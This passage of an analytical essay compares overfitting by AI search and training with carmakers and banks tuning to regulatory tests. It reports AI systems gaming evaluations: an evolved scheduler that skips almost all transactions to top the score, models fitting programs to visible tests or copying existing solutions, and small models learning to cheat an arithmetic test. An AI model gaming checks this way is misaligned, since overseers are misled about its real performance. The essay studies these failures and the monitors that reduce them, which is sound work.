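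Nearly all of the failures occurred because the compiler accepted invalid programs, such as one that defines the same variable twice. The suite's 900 programs were all valid, so adding more valid programs would never have revealed this. Part of the town's shortfall arose in the same way, because its ensemble lacked a whole type of scenario.

The 14.5-point gap probably understates the overfitting, because 150 of the 299 hidden tests came from the same suite that the developers had used. If the compiler passed all 150, it passed only about 99 of the 149 new tests, or 66 percent, and the gap on those was about 31 points.

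### Longer search

None of the reservoir and power grid studies varied search effort alone, but Zhao and colleagues recorded the gap after every step of the search. The average gap over the middle half of runs never reached zero, and it rose late in the search with two of the three outer loops. It stayed flatter with the third loop, which always kept the best version so far and developed only that one, although Codex had its largest gap with this loop. The worst tenth of runs often got worse as the search went on.

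An earlier study by the same team, reprinted in the appendix, has clearer numbers. Its agents tried to speed up 43 kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The visible score was the speed of the kernel alone, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole AI model that used it. At step 10, the share of tasks with a visible improvement was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share with a real one. By step 100, the gap was 57.8 points. This fits a search that finds most of the real gains early and mainly false ones later.

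Some of these false gains may be harmless. If a kernel takes up 2 percent of training time, doubling its speed saves 1 percent overall, which measurement noise can hide. The agent would then have made a real improvement that was too small to matter.

The study's other half does not have this problem and is closer to the town's situation. Agents wrote programs for ten scheduling, packing and similar problems. The visible score used a limited set of problem instances, and the hidden score used the full set. In 46.8 percent of cases, the program improved on the visible instances but not on the full set. With plain search, the rate was 33 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, 43 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and 56 percent for GPT-5.1-Codex. Ten problems are too few to rank the models. On the kernel tasks, Claude had the highest rate, at 84 percent.

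The team also had the agents review their own search history for signs that they were exploiting the test. When every new best score triggered a review, the rate of false gains fell from 78.5 to 59.1 percent on the kernels but rose from 44.1 to 64.8 percent on the ten other problems. Reviews at random times reduced false gains on the kernels at one frequency but not at slightly higher or lower ones, so the benefit may be partly luck.

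### Rules for renting unreliable machines

A program can also be a decision rule, like the town's rule for releasing water. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for such programs. It works like an evolutionary algorithm, but a language model rewrites the better programs instead of altering them at random. OpenEvolve is an open-source version.

In *Barbarians at the Gate*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used OpenEvolve on 11 problems in computer systems. One concerned spot instances, which are spare machines that cloud companies rent at 60 to 90 percent below the normal price but can take back at any moment. The task was to find a rule that decides at each moment whether a job with a deadline should use a spot machine, pay full price or wait. Each test scenario is a record of when spot machines were available.

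The search ran for 400 rounds, took five hours and cost less than $20. Cheng and colleagues scored candidates on 30 percent of the records to reduce overfitting. The best rule saved 7 percent more on average than the best published rule, and up to 16.7 percent more on individual records, without missing a deadline. It tracks recent availability and skips spot machines that look likely to disappear, since every switch takes time. That reasoning should also hold for records outside the search set.

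The 7 percent gain is an average over all the records, including the 30 percent that guided the search, so it could hide some overfitting. If the rule had gained 12 percent on the search records, it would have gained only about 4.9 percent on the others. Averaging over only the other 70 percent would have avoided this problem.

Cheng and colleagues also say that a search limited to a single pattern of availability produced rules that did worse on other records. As direct evidence of overfitting by an AI planner, this is weaker than it sounds. The appendix presents the test only as a chart, with no figures in the text, and the caption describes a comparison between searching on 3 percent of the training records and searching on all of them. The sequel, *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), describes what appears to be the same chart and says that the savings curves have similar shapes in both cases.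 The new rule and the two older ones also appear in the same order. The training records were 30 percent of the total, so searching on about 1 percent of all the records gave much the same results as searching on 30 percent.

The search may have overfitted so little because spot machines behave in similar ways everywhere, or because a rule that waits for stable machines is simple to find. The charts don't show which explanation is right.

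### A scheduler that skipped the work

Cheng and colleagues argue that problems like these suit AI search because the answers are easy to check. For example, they say, anyone can verify whether a load-balancing program schedules all of its assigned tasks. But their team's benchmark for scheduling database transactions did not check whether all the transactions were scheduled.

The aim there is to put 100 transactions in an order that lets the database finish them quickly. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion*, ran three search methods on the problem, each with 40 separate runs of 200 rounds. The score is one million divided by one more than the total running time over three workloads. These are the best programs that each method found:

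| Search method | Score | Running time | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's program ran one transaction in each workload and skipped the other 99. The evaluator checked that the program listed no transaction twice, but not that it listed every transaction.

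Held-out scenarios do not protect against this. Each evaluation uses random workloads, so Oved and colleagues rescored the best program from each run to remove the effect of a lucky draw. The program still came first, because skipping 99 transactions out of 100 is fast on any workload. The gap between search and held-out scores would be close to zero, and the evaluator part would account for the whole shortfall. Similarly, if the town's simulator measured deliveries only to connected households, a rule that disconnected most of the town would pass in every climate, including 10,000 new ones.

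Only two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found the trick. A single run would have had a 5 percent chance of finding it, compared with 15 percent for three runs, 44 percent for ten and 76 percent for twenty. More search made the winning plan more likely to be worthless, but it also exposed a flaw that a small study would probably have missed. Oved and colleagues see this as a reason to run more searches, which makes sense if somebody reads the winning program.

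A score more than four times the previous record invites suspicion. OpenEvolve's program is more worrying because it looked like an ordinary improvement. It beat the legitimate program by only 13 percent, dropping about 45 transactions in one workload and completing the other two workloads.

The flaw also affected the comparison of methods. AdaEvolve had the highest average score per run, 4,766, compared with 4,255 for EvoX and 4,229 for OpenEvolve. If both of its cheating runs scored about 21,000, its other 38 runs averaged only about 3,900, the lowest of the three.

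Preventing the planner from editing the evaluator wouldn't have helped either, because none of these programs edited the scoring code and all of them met every condition it checked.

### Rules that met new workloads and new games

Several groups have had AI systems write decision rules in a simulator and then tried the rules on scenarios that the search hadn't used. In *Agentic Architect* (2026), an AI system wrote rules for parts of a computer processor. One kind of rule decides which data to discard when the processor's small, fast memory is full. The search scored such rules on 58 recordings of programs at work, and the researchers re-scored them on 155 others, including workloads from Google that were new to the search. The percentages show how much faster the simulated processor ran than with a common reference rule:

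| Rule | 58 search recordings | 155 held-out recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Mockingjay, written by people | 5.9% | 1.7% |
| EVO-MJ, an AI rewrite of Mockingjay | 6.0% | 2.4% |
| EVO-LRU, an AI rewrite of a simple older rule | 4.9% | 4.0% |

EVO-MJ lost more than half of its advantage on the new recordings. Mockingjay, a human-designed rule, lost even more, so the new recordings were probably harder to speed up and the search probably wasn't the main cause of the loss. Mockingjay's designers may also have tuned it to programs like those in the search set, in which case it was overfitted too.

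The drop still matters for the choice of rule, because a planner who looked only at the search scores would have picked EVO-MJ, although EVO-LRU was clearly better on the held-out recordings. This happened less in the other parts of the processor. The best rules for fetching data in advance were the same on both sets. Among rules that predict a program's next step, the only reversal was a rule that led another by 0.12 percent on the search set and trailed it by 0.7 percent on the larger held-out set.

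In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind examined an evolved program to see which parts had overfitted. They used AlphaEvolve to write algorithms that learn to play games with hidden information, such as poker. The score is exploitability, the amount a perfect opponent could gain against the finished strategy, so lower is better. AlphaEvolve scored candidates on four small games, and the researchers then tested the winner on 14 others.

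The winner was a complicated program with several interacting parts. Li and colleagues removed these one at a time, and then removed all but three to make a simplified version. They report the results on a logarithmic scale, which converts to these changes in exploitability:

| Change to the evolved algorithm | 4 search games | 14 unseen games |
|---|---|---|
| Without a part that tracks how volatile the game is | 7 times worse | 7% worse |
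| Without a part that boosts some of the signals it learns from | 9 times worse | 1.6 times worse |
| Without a delay of 500 rounds before it starts averaging its strategies | 180,000 times worse | 100 times worse |
| Simplified version with three core parts | 6 times worse | 1.3 times better |

The volatility tracker improved results on the search games sevenfold and did almost nothing elsewhere, which is the clearest measurement of an overfitted feature in any of these experiments. The tracker was nearly harmless, though, since the original algorithm had the lowest exploitability on 15 of the 18 games when compared with algorithms written by people, and the simplified one had the lowest on 14 in a similar comparison. A second algorithm, for a different method of solving games, showed the same pattern, and its simplified version was about 13 percent better on the unseen games.

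The advantages of the simplified versions are small and could have come partly from selection. Li and colleagues used results on the unseen games to help judge which parts to keep, so those games were not a fully independent test. They ran only one search per method, and three families of games appear in both the search set and the unseen set. Their summary for the four search games averages the middle half of the results, so it uses only two of them.

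AlphaEvolve scored every algorithm after exactly 1,000 rounds, and the evolved algorithm ignores the first 500 when it averages its strategies. Removing that delay hurts performance on the unseen games more than removing any other part. On the search games, only removing the part that predicts how opponents will shift hurts more. Delaying the average may be a good idea in general, but a delay of 500 rounds may also suit a test that ends at 1,000. Someone who stopped at round 400 would have no averaged strategy at all. The 14 unseen games can't settle this, because they also stop at 1,000 rounds.

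Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms*, tested an AI-written radio receiver on simulated conditions that the search had not used. Receivers normally rely on known reference signals to work out how the surroundings distort a transmission, and the AI system had to write one that works without them. It produced 1,240 working candidates in 42 generations, all scored on one model of how radio waves travel. The researchers then compared the chosen receiver with others on two different models, one with a direct line of sight and one without, and report that it matched the best neural network for the task. That network had learned from the same single model as the search, so the match means that the two carried over about equally well, though both may have lost accuracy.

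All of these rules control computers, games or radios. None of the experiments tested AI-written rules for a reservoir or a power grid in unseen climates. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey of AI-written rules for data centers, warns that such rules can overfit the evaluator and notes that several studies report reward hacking. Of the leading systems it compares, only some have reported tests on real machines, and only AlphaEvolve has reported production use.

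The AI planners also had an advantage over a town's planners, because a processor designer can record hundreds of programs to use as tests, more than the number of floods a reservoir manager can record.

### Searching against a learned evaluator

When a real test takes days, researchers often replace it with a statistical model that predicts the result. In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained such a model to predict how brightly variants of a fluorescent protein glow, using variants close to the natural one. They then ran a search that kept using the same model to look for brighter proteins further from the natural one. The predicted score of the selected proteins rose to about 5.6 as their measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

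This is the extremal version of Goodhart's law, and more proteins from the original neighborhood would not have shown the problem.

One remedy is to let an AI system rewrite the evaluator along with the plans. The language model writes several candidate evaluators, each with its own equations and conditions, and every real test result helps determine which ones to trust. The system uses the evaluators only to choose which plans to test next. A plan can't become the current best, or a parent of later plans, until it has passed a real test. In five design problems, including battery charging and network traffic control, this method achieved 99 percent of ordinary search's improvement with 59 percent fewer real tests.

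AI-written evaluators can be better than statistical ones when data is scarce. In another experiment, the task was to predict how many computers can send data at once before a network starts losing packets. A language model wrote an evaluator, which was calibrated with 12 simulations. In eight new network settings, its predictions were off by 0.5 steps on average, compared with more than 2 steps for the best conventional model. The language model already had the knowledge that a network copes well until it reaches its capacity and then fails abruptly, so it didn't have to learn this from the data.

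A town could use a similar approach, searching with a quick simulator and testing the plans it finds with a slower, detailed hydrological model. The town would use the detailed model's results to correct the simulator for the kinds of plans the search had reached. But it would still be assuming that the detailed model is correct, and nobody can check that model against a real reservoir at every step.

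### Whether stronger models leave a smaller gap

Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models, as measured by the general-knowledge exam MMLU, had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test scores. All of the models scored nearly the same on the visible tests, but the stronger ones did much better on the hidden tests. They also produced more genuine solutions and fewer programs whose features worked only in isolation. This supports the argument that a capable planner finds the general solution instead of fitting the test.

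But hidden tests that combine features are harder, so a better programmer would do better on them even if neither programmer tried to game the tests. The smaller gap may therefore show only that the stronger models write better programs. Even the strongest models had a gap, and the tasks were the same size for every model. The gap grows with task size, so if people give more capable models larger tasks, that growth could cancel the improvement.

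The Qwen team, which develops Alibaba's AI models, is more pessimistic. In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), it argues that no fixed scoring rule can stay effective as models improve, so developers must keep rebuilding their tests. Its evidence comes from reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself to earn higher scores, whereas the searches described earlier changed only the program.

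The Qwen team reviewed how one of its smaller models solved programming tasks during training. In 30 percent of attempts, the model fitted its work to the visible tests. These attempts succeeded 51.6 percent of the time, compared with an average of 60 percent, perhaps because the model resorted to this when it was stuck. In 4.3 percent of attempts, the model took another shortcut by tracking down an existing solution, and 72.3 percent of those attempts succeeded.

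The team then added an automatic check of each task's quality and a monitor that watches how the model works, not just whether its program passes. On three standard benchmarks, the share of tasks the model solved by cheating fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent, and the share it solved honestly rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent. Better supervision can therefore remove most of the cheating and improve real performance. The experiment doesn't test the claim that a fixed rule must eventually fail, because it compares training with and without these safeguards instead of weaker and stronger models.

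Khalifa and colleagues compared several models in a setting where only cheating can produce a gap. When they trained eight small models to pass the arithmetic test, two learned to cheat and the other six improved at the puzzles. They then showed those six about 15,600 solutions written by o4-mini, 1.2 percent of which were cheats, and repeated the training. Several then learned to cheat within 100 steps. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated in over 96 percent of final attempts.

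Larger models were often more susceptible to learning to cheat, though all of the models were tiny by late 2026 standards. Cheating rates peaked at 80 to 90 percent during training in two models with 7 and 8 billion adjustable parameters, and stayed below 20 percent in two with 3 and 4 billion. But Llama 3.1, which also has 8 billion, hardly cheated at all, so size alone doesn't determine how much a model cheats. When a higher share of the examples contained cheats, even some of the small models learned to cheat often.

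As cheating spread, some models stopped giving correct answers they had been able to find before. The cheating also carried over to programming problems the models hadn't trained on. Training a planner to pass one set of stress tests could therefore teach it to look for loopholes in the next set too.

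## Real tests that are announced in advance

Regulators test car designs and bank portfolios with methods that the companies know at least partly in advance. Carmakers and banks have thousands of skilled employees and can earn a lot of money from a good score. Car test results can also be compared with drivers' actual fuel use and crashes, whereas the reservoir studies have no real-world results.

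### Fuel use in the laboratory and on the road

The European Union measures a new car's carbon dioxide emissions, which are proportional to its fuel use, by running the car on rollers in a laboratory through a fixed sequence of speeds. Until 2017 this sequence was the New European Driving Cycle, which regulators had last amended in the 1990s. In 2009 the EU limited the average measured emissions of each company's new cars and set penalties for exceeding the limits. The official average then began to fall by about 3 percent a year instead of 1 percent.

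The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, compares these results with fuel use on the road. Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, combined records from about 1.3 million cars in eight countries, including drivers' fuel logs, company fuel cards and magazine test drives. Road emissions were about 8 percent above the official figure for cars from 2001 and 39 percent above it for cars from 2017. They also estimated the EU's average road emissions using only Spritmonitor, a German website where drivers log their fuel:

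| Year | Official average (g/km) | Estimate for the road (g/km) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 12 (7%) |
| 2008 | 154 | 178 | 24 (16%) |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 44 (37%) |

After 2008 the official average fell by 35 grams and the road estimate by 15, so a little under half of the official improvement also occurred on the road. This suggests that companies did more than game the test. But the largest yearly drop on the road, 6 grams, came in 2009, during a recession in which buyers may have chosen smaller cars.

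Much of the rest came from how companies prepared for the test. The laboratory sets the rollers' resistance to imitate air drag and tire friction. Manufacturers supplied the resistance values, and independent testers who repeated the measurements got higher ones. Tietge and colleagues cite one estimate that these values explain more than a third of the gap, and another that tolerances and leeway in the laboratory procedure explain more than half. The estimates come from different studies and may overlap. Technology contributed a smaller share. Air conditioning stays off during the test, for example, and systems that stop the engine at red lights save more fuel in the laboratory than on the road.

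The test used the same sequence of speeds every time, so nothing in it corresponds to the town's sampling part. The gentle driving cycle corresponds to the ensemble part, and the resistance values that companies supplied correspond to the evaluator part.

A gap could have other explanations. *Fuel consumption and CO2 emissions from passenger cars in Europe*, a 2017 review, confirms that driving style, traffic and the car's configuration strongly affect fuel use. These factors can explain why a gap exists, but they can explain its growth only if driving changed a great deal between 2001 and 2017. Earlier ICCT reports found that driver behavior and biofuels could not account for the growth. The same difference is also a larger percentage of a smaller official figure, but this effect is small, because the 12 grams of 2001 would have been only 10 percent of the 2017 figure. People who log their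 fuel online may be unusual drivers, but a survey designed to represent the German population gave similar results.

The gap jumped when companies launched a new generation of a model or gave it a major facelift, which also suggests tuning. However, a redesign brings new technology too, so it is unclear from the timing how much of each jump came from better preparation for the test.

The gap stopped growing after 2015. By then companies had met that year's target, and the next one was years away. Tietge and colleagues suggest several other reasons, including fewer new models before a change of test, fewer diesel cars, which tend to have larger gaps, and closer public scrutiny. Companies may also have used up most of the flexibility in the procedure. If a fixed test has a limited number of loopholes, the gap would level off even with companies searching as hard as before.

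### Software that recognized the test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in its diesel cars that detected an emissions test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained such software.

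This software is the lookup-table plan in a real product. A car tested with unrealistically favorable resistance values behaves the same way everywhere, and only its score is wrong. Legally, choosing such values uses the latitude in the test procedure, whereas the software defeats the procedure. The software also affected a different pollutant, so it does not explain the gap in fuel use.

The two practices need different checks. An independent laboratory that takes a car from a dealer and measures its resistance again will catch flattering values. The same laboratory would find nothing wrong with a Volkswagen, because the software would detect the second test as easily as the first. Researchers exposed the software by measuring emissions with portable instruments in cars on ordinary roads. According to the European Commission, EU law has since required national authorities to test cars already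 in use. A separate on-road test now covers nitrogen oxides.

### A new test, and meters in every car

The EU phased in a more realistic laboratory test, the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure, from 2017. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?*, used Spritmonitor records to compare road emissions with the figures from the old and new tests. For cars registered in 2018, road emissions were 30 percent above the old test's figures and about 8 percent above the new test's. The gap under the new test grew to about 12 percent for cars from 2023 and seems to have stopped growing in 2024.

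New cars in the EU have also had to carry meters that record fuel use and distance since 2021. Díaz and colleagues analyzed data from almost 8 million cars and calculated a gap, excluding plug-in hybrids, of 18 percent for cars registered in 2021 and 19 percent for 2023. These figures are higher than the website's, probably because the meters cover company cars, which tend to have larger gaps. The Commission's first results for 2021 were 23.7 percent for petrol cars and 18.1 percent for diesel, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life conditions*. Díaz and colleagues used later, larger releases of the data and got about 18 percent for both fuels.

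The gap between official and road emissions is far larger for plug-in hybrids, which can run on a charged battery or on fuel. Their official figure depends on an assumed share of electric driving, which rises with the car's electric range. A company can therefore lower the official figure by fitting a bigger battery, whether or not owners plug the car in. Road emissions were 265 percent above the official value for plug-in hybrids registered in 2021 and 401 percent above it for those registered in 2023. In 2024, plug-in hybrids emitted 145 grams per kilometer against an official 24, according to an analysis by the campaign group Transport & Environment reported in The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*.

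This can happen without anyone cheating, and buyers also have their own reasons for wanting a longer range. But the scoring rule rewards selling these cars to people who won't charge them, which affects the averages. Among cars with tailpipe emissions, the official average fell by 16 percent between 2018 and 2023, while the estimated road average fell by 1 percent.

Changing the test also gave carmakers a new way to game it. The EU planned to set its 2025 targets as percentage cuts from a starting level based on companies' own results on the new test. Transport & Environment's *Ending the cheating and collusion* accused the industry of planning to test cars twice, aiming for low figures on the old test to meet current targets and high figures on the new test to make later cuts easier. It calculated that raising the new results by 10 grams per kilometer would erase more than half of the fuel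 savings expected by 2025.

Such a plan would produce the small gap in 2018 and its later growth, because inflated laboratory figures are closer to on-road figures. The same pattern would also appear if companies had started honestly and gradually learned the new test, so the gap alone cannot show whether the accusation is true.

### Crash tests and the untested side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, rates how well new cars protect people in a crash. In its original frontal test, from 1995, 40 percent of the car's width hits a barrier at 40 miles per hour. Nearly every model eventually earned the top rating, "good". IIHS found that about a quarter of the frontal crashes that still killed or seriously injured drivers of these cars involved only the outer edge of the front.

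In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety added a test in which only 25 percent of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a rigid barrier. The impact largely misses the main structure that absorbs energy in other frontal crashes. Of the first 11 cars tested, all midsize luxury or near-luxury models, two were rated good, one acceptable, four marginal and four poor (Claims Journal, 2012). The low ratings don't necessarily mean that the institute's older frontal test had made cars worse in this kind of crash. A design from before 1995, when the older test began, might have done just as badly, since nobody had yet had a reason to prepare for such an impact.

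Carmakers responded quickly. By 2016, 13 companies had changed the structure of 97 models, and nearly three quarters of these then earned a good rating. IIHS engineers wondered what had happened on the other side of the car. They ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs, all of which had a good rating for the driver. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the results:

| Model | Passenger-side rating | Difference from the driver's side |
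|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson | good | similar structural performance |
| Buick Encore | acceptable | almost identical structure, but the dummy's head slid between two airbags |
| Honda CR-V | acceptable | slightly more intrusion into the cabin |
| Mazda CX-5 | acceptable | substantially more intrusion |
| Subaru Forester | marginal | substantially more intrusion |
| Nissan Rogue | marginal | 10 inches more intrusion |
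| Toyota RAV4 | poor | 13 inches more intrusion, and the door opened |

Only the Rogue and the RAV4 looked different on the two sides once engineers had removed the bumper covers. The makers of the CX-5 and the Forester had probably used thicker or stronger metal on the driver's side, a difference that isn't visible from outside.

Cars are never perfectly symmetrical. The brackets that hold the steering wheel and pedals may brace the driver's footwell, and identical crashes give slightly different results. IIHS thinks this variation could account for the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V, but a difference of 10 or 13 inches is much harder to explain that way.

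The engineers also ran the old 40 percent test on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both performed about as well as on the driver's side. Many models are sold worldwide, and regulators in countries that drive on the left run that test on the right side of the car. Only IIHS ran the 25 percent test, and only on the driver's side. The RAV4 protected both sides in the 40 percent test but only the driver's side in the 25 percent test. This comparison is the closest thing to a control in any of these cases, although it covers just two cars.

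IIHS had encouraged the companies to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models sooner, because every car has a driver and many carry no passenger. The companies were therefore not hiding anything, and passengers may have been no worse off than before the test existed. People were misled only if they thought the good rating covered the whole front of the car. After IIHS introduced passenger-side ratings in 2017, companies improved that side too, and nearly every model now earns a good rating on both sides.

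Teoh and Monfort (2023), in *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, found that drivers of cars rated good were 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated poor. The reduction was 11 percent for cars rated acceptable and 5 percent for cars rated marginal, though the 5 percent reduction was not statistically significant. The analysis controlled for the driver's age and sex, the car's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash.

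US crash records don't distinguish edge crashes from other frontal crashes, so the 12 percent is an average over all frontal crashes. If edge crashes caused a quarter of the deaths and the rating made no difference in other crashes, the risk in edge crashes would have to fall by almost half to produce that average. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) also concludes that the effect on edge crashes is probably much larger than 12 percent.

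The drivers may also have differed. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, note that people in lower-rated cars wear seat belts less often, and the 2023 analysis doesn't list belt use among its factors. They found that a good rating on the driver-side test was associated with a death rate 20 percent lower for people wearing belts and 25 percent lower for people without them, so belt use doesn't explain the whole difference. But this comparison doesn't adjust for age, sex or vehicle weight, and it measures deaths per registered car, not per crash, so it also includes any difference in how often the cars crash.

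For the passenger-side test, the differences were only 3 percent with belts and 16 percent without. The extra test may have brought little benefit, or too few deaths may have occurred since 2017 to measure one. Across all its frontal, side and roof tests, IIHS estimates that better-rated cars saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024. The estimate assumes that without the tests, the share of good-rated cars would have stayed where it was when each test began. IIHS is evaluating its own program. In a 2024 report on vehicle technology, the US road safety agency mostly declined to credit test programs with saving lives because other improvements arrived at the same time.

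### Bank stress tests and secrecy

Since the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve has tested large banks against hypothetical recessions. It specifies how far employment, house prices and markets fall, uses its own models to project each bank's losses, and sets how much capital the bank must hold as a cushion. A bank would earn more for its shareholders if it could hold less capital against the same risks, so it has a strong reason to learn what the models overlook.

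Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, examined four rounds of published results, beginning in 2009. Projected losses in 2013 and 2014 were almost perfectly correlated among the banks tested in both years, so anyone who knew how a bank's losses compared with other banks' in 2013 could have predicted how they would compare in 2014. Glasserman and Tangirala called the results "arguably less informative" and recommended more diverse scenarios.

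Results can be predictable even if banks don't tune their portfolios, because a bank's loans change little in a year, and similar scenarios and models applied to similar loans give similar losses. But predictability makes tuning easier, because a bank can use last year's result to work out how the Fed will treat a particular kind of asset.

The usual argument for keeping the models secret is that secrecy prevents such tuning. Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams examined this argument in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. As a simplified example, suppose the Fed's model assumes a 5 percent loss on every business loan in a recession, while a bank knows that some of its loans would lose 3 percent and others 10. If the bank knows the model, it can make more of the risky loans, which pay higher interest, and still pass. If the model is secret, the bank can't be sure that the test will assume such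 a small loss on those loans.

Secrecy may also lead the bank to avoid the loans that would lose 3 percent, because the hidden model might use a loss rate of 12 percent, and sound businesses then go without credit. The regulator can compensate by making a secret test easier to pass. Leitner and Williams show that disclosure can still be better, for example when the regulator is very uncertain about the bank's own characteristics. The right choice depends on how much harmful risk a published model would encourage and how much useful lending a secret one would prevent, and nobody has good measurements of either.

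In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would revise the test, and bank groups sued it the same month for more transparency and a say in the rules. In 2025 the Fed proposed publishing its models and scenarios for comment. Its board adopted the final rules by six votes to one on September 30, 2026 (Campbell 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The public will be able to comment each year on the scenarios and on major changes to the models. From 2028, a bank's cushion will depend on the average of its last two results.

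Bao Yilong (鲍奕龙, 2026), in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a Chinese news report, covers the Federal Reserve's 6–1 vote to change its bank stress tests. Michael Barr, the governor who voted against, warned that the changes would significantly weaken the test and therefore the banks' resilience. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, wants the Fed to stop setting capital with an exercise he regards as increasingly hollow, and to use stress tests flexibly to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. Two bank associations argue that public scrutiny makes the test more accurate and lets banks plan their capital more prudently. One of them, the Bank Policy Institute, has itself asked whether a transparent test would become too predictable.

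A bank can rearrange its assets to suit the scenario only if it sees the scenario before the date on which the Fed records them. Published models, however, stay much the same from year to year, so a bank can keep choosing assets whose risks they understate.

The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Averaging two years of results would achieve this by itself if each year's result varied independently around a steady level. The average would then change each year by half the difference between the new result and the one it replaces, and that difference would typically be as large as an ordinary yearly change. The drawback is a slower response, because a bank that takes on more risk will at first see only half the effect on its requirement.

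### How the remedies compare

Keeping a test secret helps when the goal is to measure, but not when the goal is to change behavior. Carmakers strengthened the front corners of their cars because they knew what the barrier would hit. Official fuel figures also have to be reproducible so that laboratories can compare cars fairly, which means the test procedure can't be secret. The Fed tests banks for both purposes, to measure their strength and to steer them away from risk. Each published result also reveals more about a secret model.

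Replacing a test makes its results informative again for a while. The switch of fuel tests immediately cut the gap by more than 20 points. When IIHS introduced the 25 percent crash test, only about 10 percent of the cars it tested earned a good rating, which showed buyers large differences that the old test had hidden. Nearly every car now does well, so the test hardly distinguishes between them, but it still discourages companies from going back to weaker structures. IIHS dropped its roof-strength test in 2022 for similar reasons, and because federal standards had become about as strict.

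The same thing happened with side crashes. All 18 midsize SUVs in IIHS's *Most midsize SUVs perform well in new side test* had a good rating on the original side test, but on the updated test two were rated acceptable and six marginal.

Adding tests while keeping the old ones avoids the risk that companies will undo earlier improvements. The Fed is doing this in a small way by giving banks with large trading businesses two market shocks a year and counting the worse result. A portfolio that does well under one shock must also hold up under the other. But each added test covers only the weakness its designers thought of, as IIHS found when it added a driver-side test and then needed one for the passenger's side.

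Measuring cars in everyday use comes closest to the result people care about. Preparing for a laboratory test cannot change how much fuel 8 million cars burned on the road. But these measurements arrive late. By the time of the 2026 analysis, meter data covered about 42 percent of the cars registered in 2021 and 13 percent of those registered in 2023. Teoh and Monfort needed crash data from 2012 to 2020 to assess a test that began in 2012.

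The meters also have no effect until a regulator uses their readings in the score. By 2026, the Commission has to assess whether it can adjust each company's results for its road emissions, starting in 2030. Díaz and colleagues want it to lower the targets of companies whose gap grows, as early as 2027. Carmakers are meanwhile asking the EU to cancel a correction for plug-in hybrids that is due in 2027. If road data begins to determine penalties, the accuracy of the meters will matter as resistance values once did. Tietge and colleagues recommended checking both the meters and the resistance values on cars already in use.

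For banks, only a severe recession could provide this kind of measurement, and even then governments may intervene before the losses occur. Every large bank passed the 2026 test, and the banks then returned a record amount to their shareholders. They may have passed because they are strong, because the scenario was mild or because they had adapted to the test, and the published results are consistent with all three explanations.

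### What the missing control groups hide

There are no data on how European cars would have changed without fuel targets, or with targets and an unannounced test. The 15 grams saved on the road after 2008 understates the benefit of the standards if cars would otherwise have become heavier and used more fuel, and overstates it if engines would have improved anyway. The records also don't show whether the engineers who worked on passing the test would otherwise have worked on saving fuel. If so, the tuning made cars worse than they would have been, as well as making the official figures look better.

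The crash-test evidence has a similar gap because IIHS did not run the passenger-side test on earlier versions of the seven SUVs. It therefore can't say whether companies left the passenger's side unchanged or cut back on it while they strengthened the driver's side.

We also can't tell from these cases whether more skilled organizations overfit more. Toyota had the smallest average fuel gap of the 19 largest brands between 2021 and 2023, about 9 percent, excluding plug-in hybrids, while Renault and Fiat had about 26 percent. Yet Toyota also made the SUV with the worst passenger-side result in 2016. The years and products differ, and Toyota's small fuel gap may partly reflect the kinds of car it sells or the people who buy them. Still, Toyota did well outside one test and badly outside another, so the gap between tested and untested performance probably depends at least as much on what each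 test doesn't measure as on the engineers' skill.
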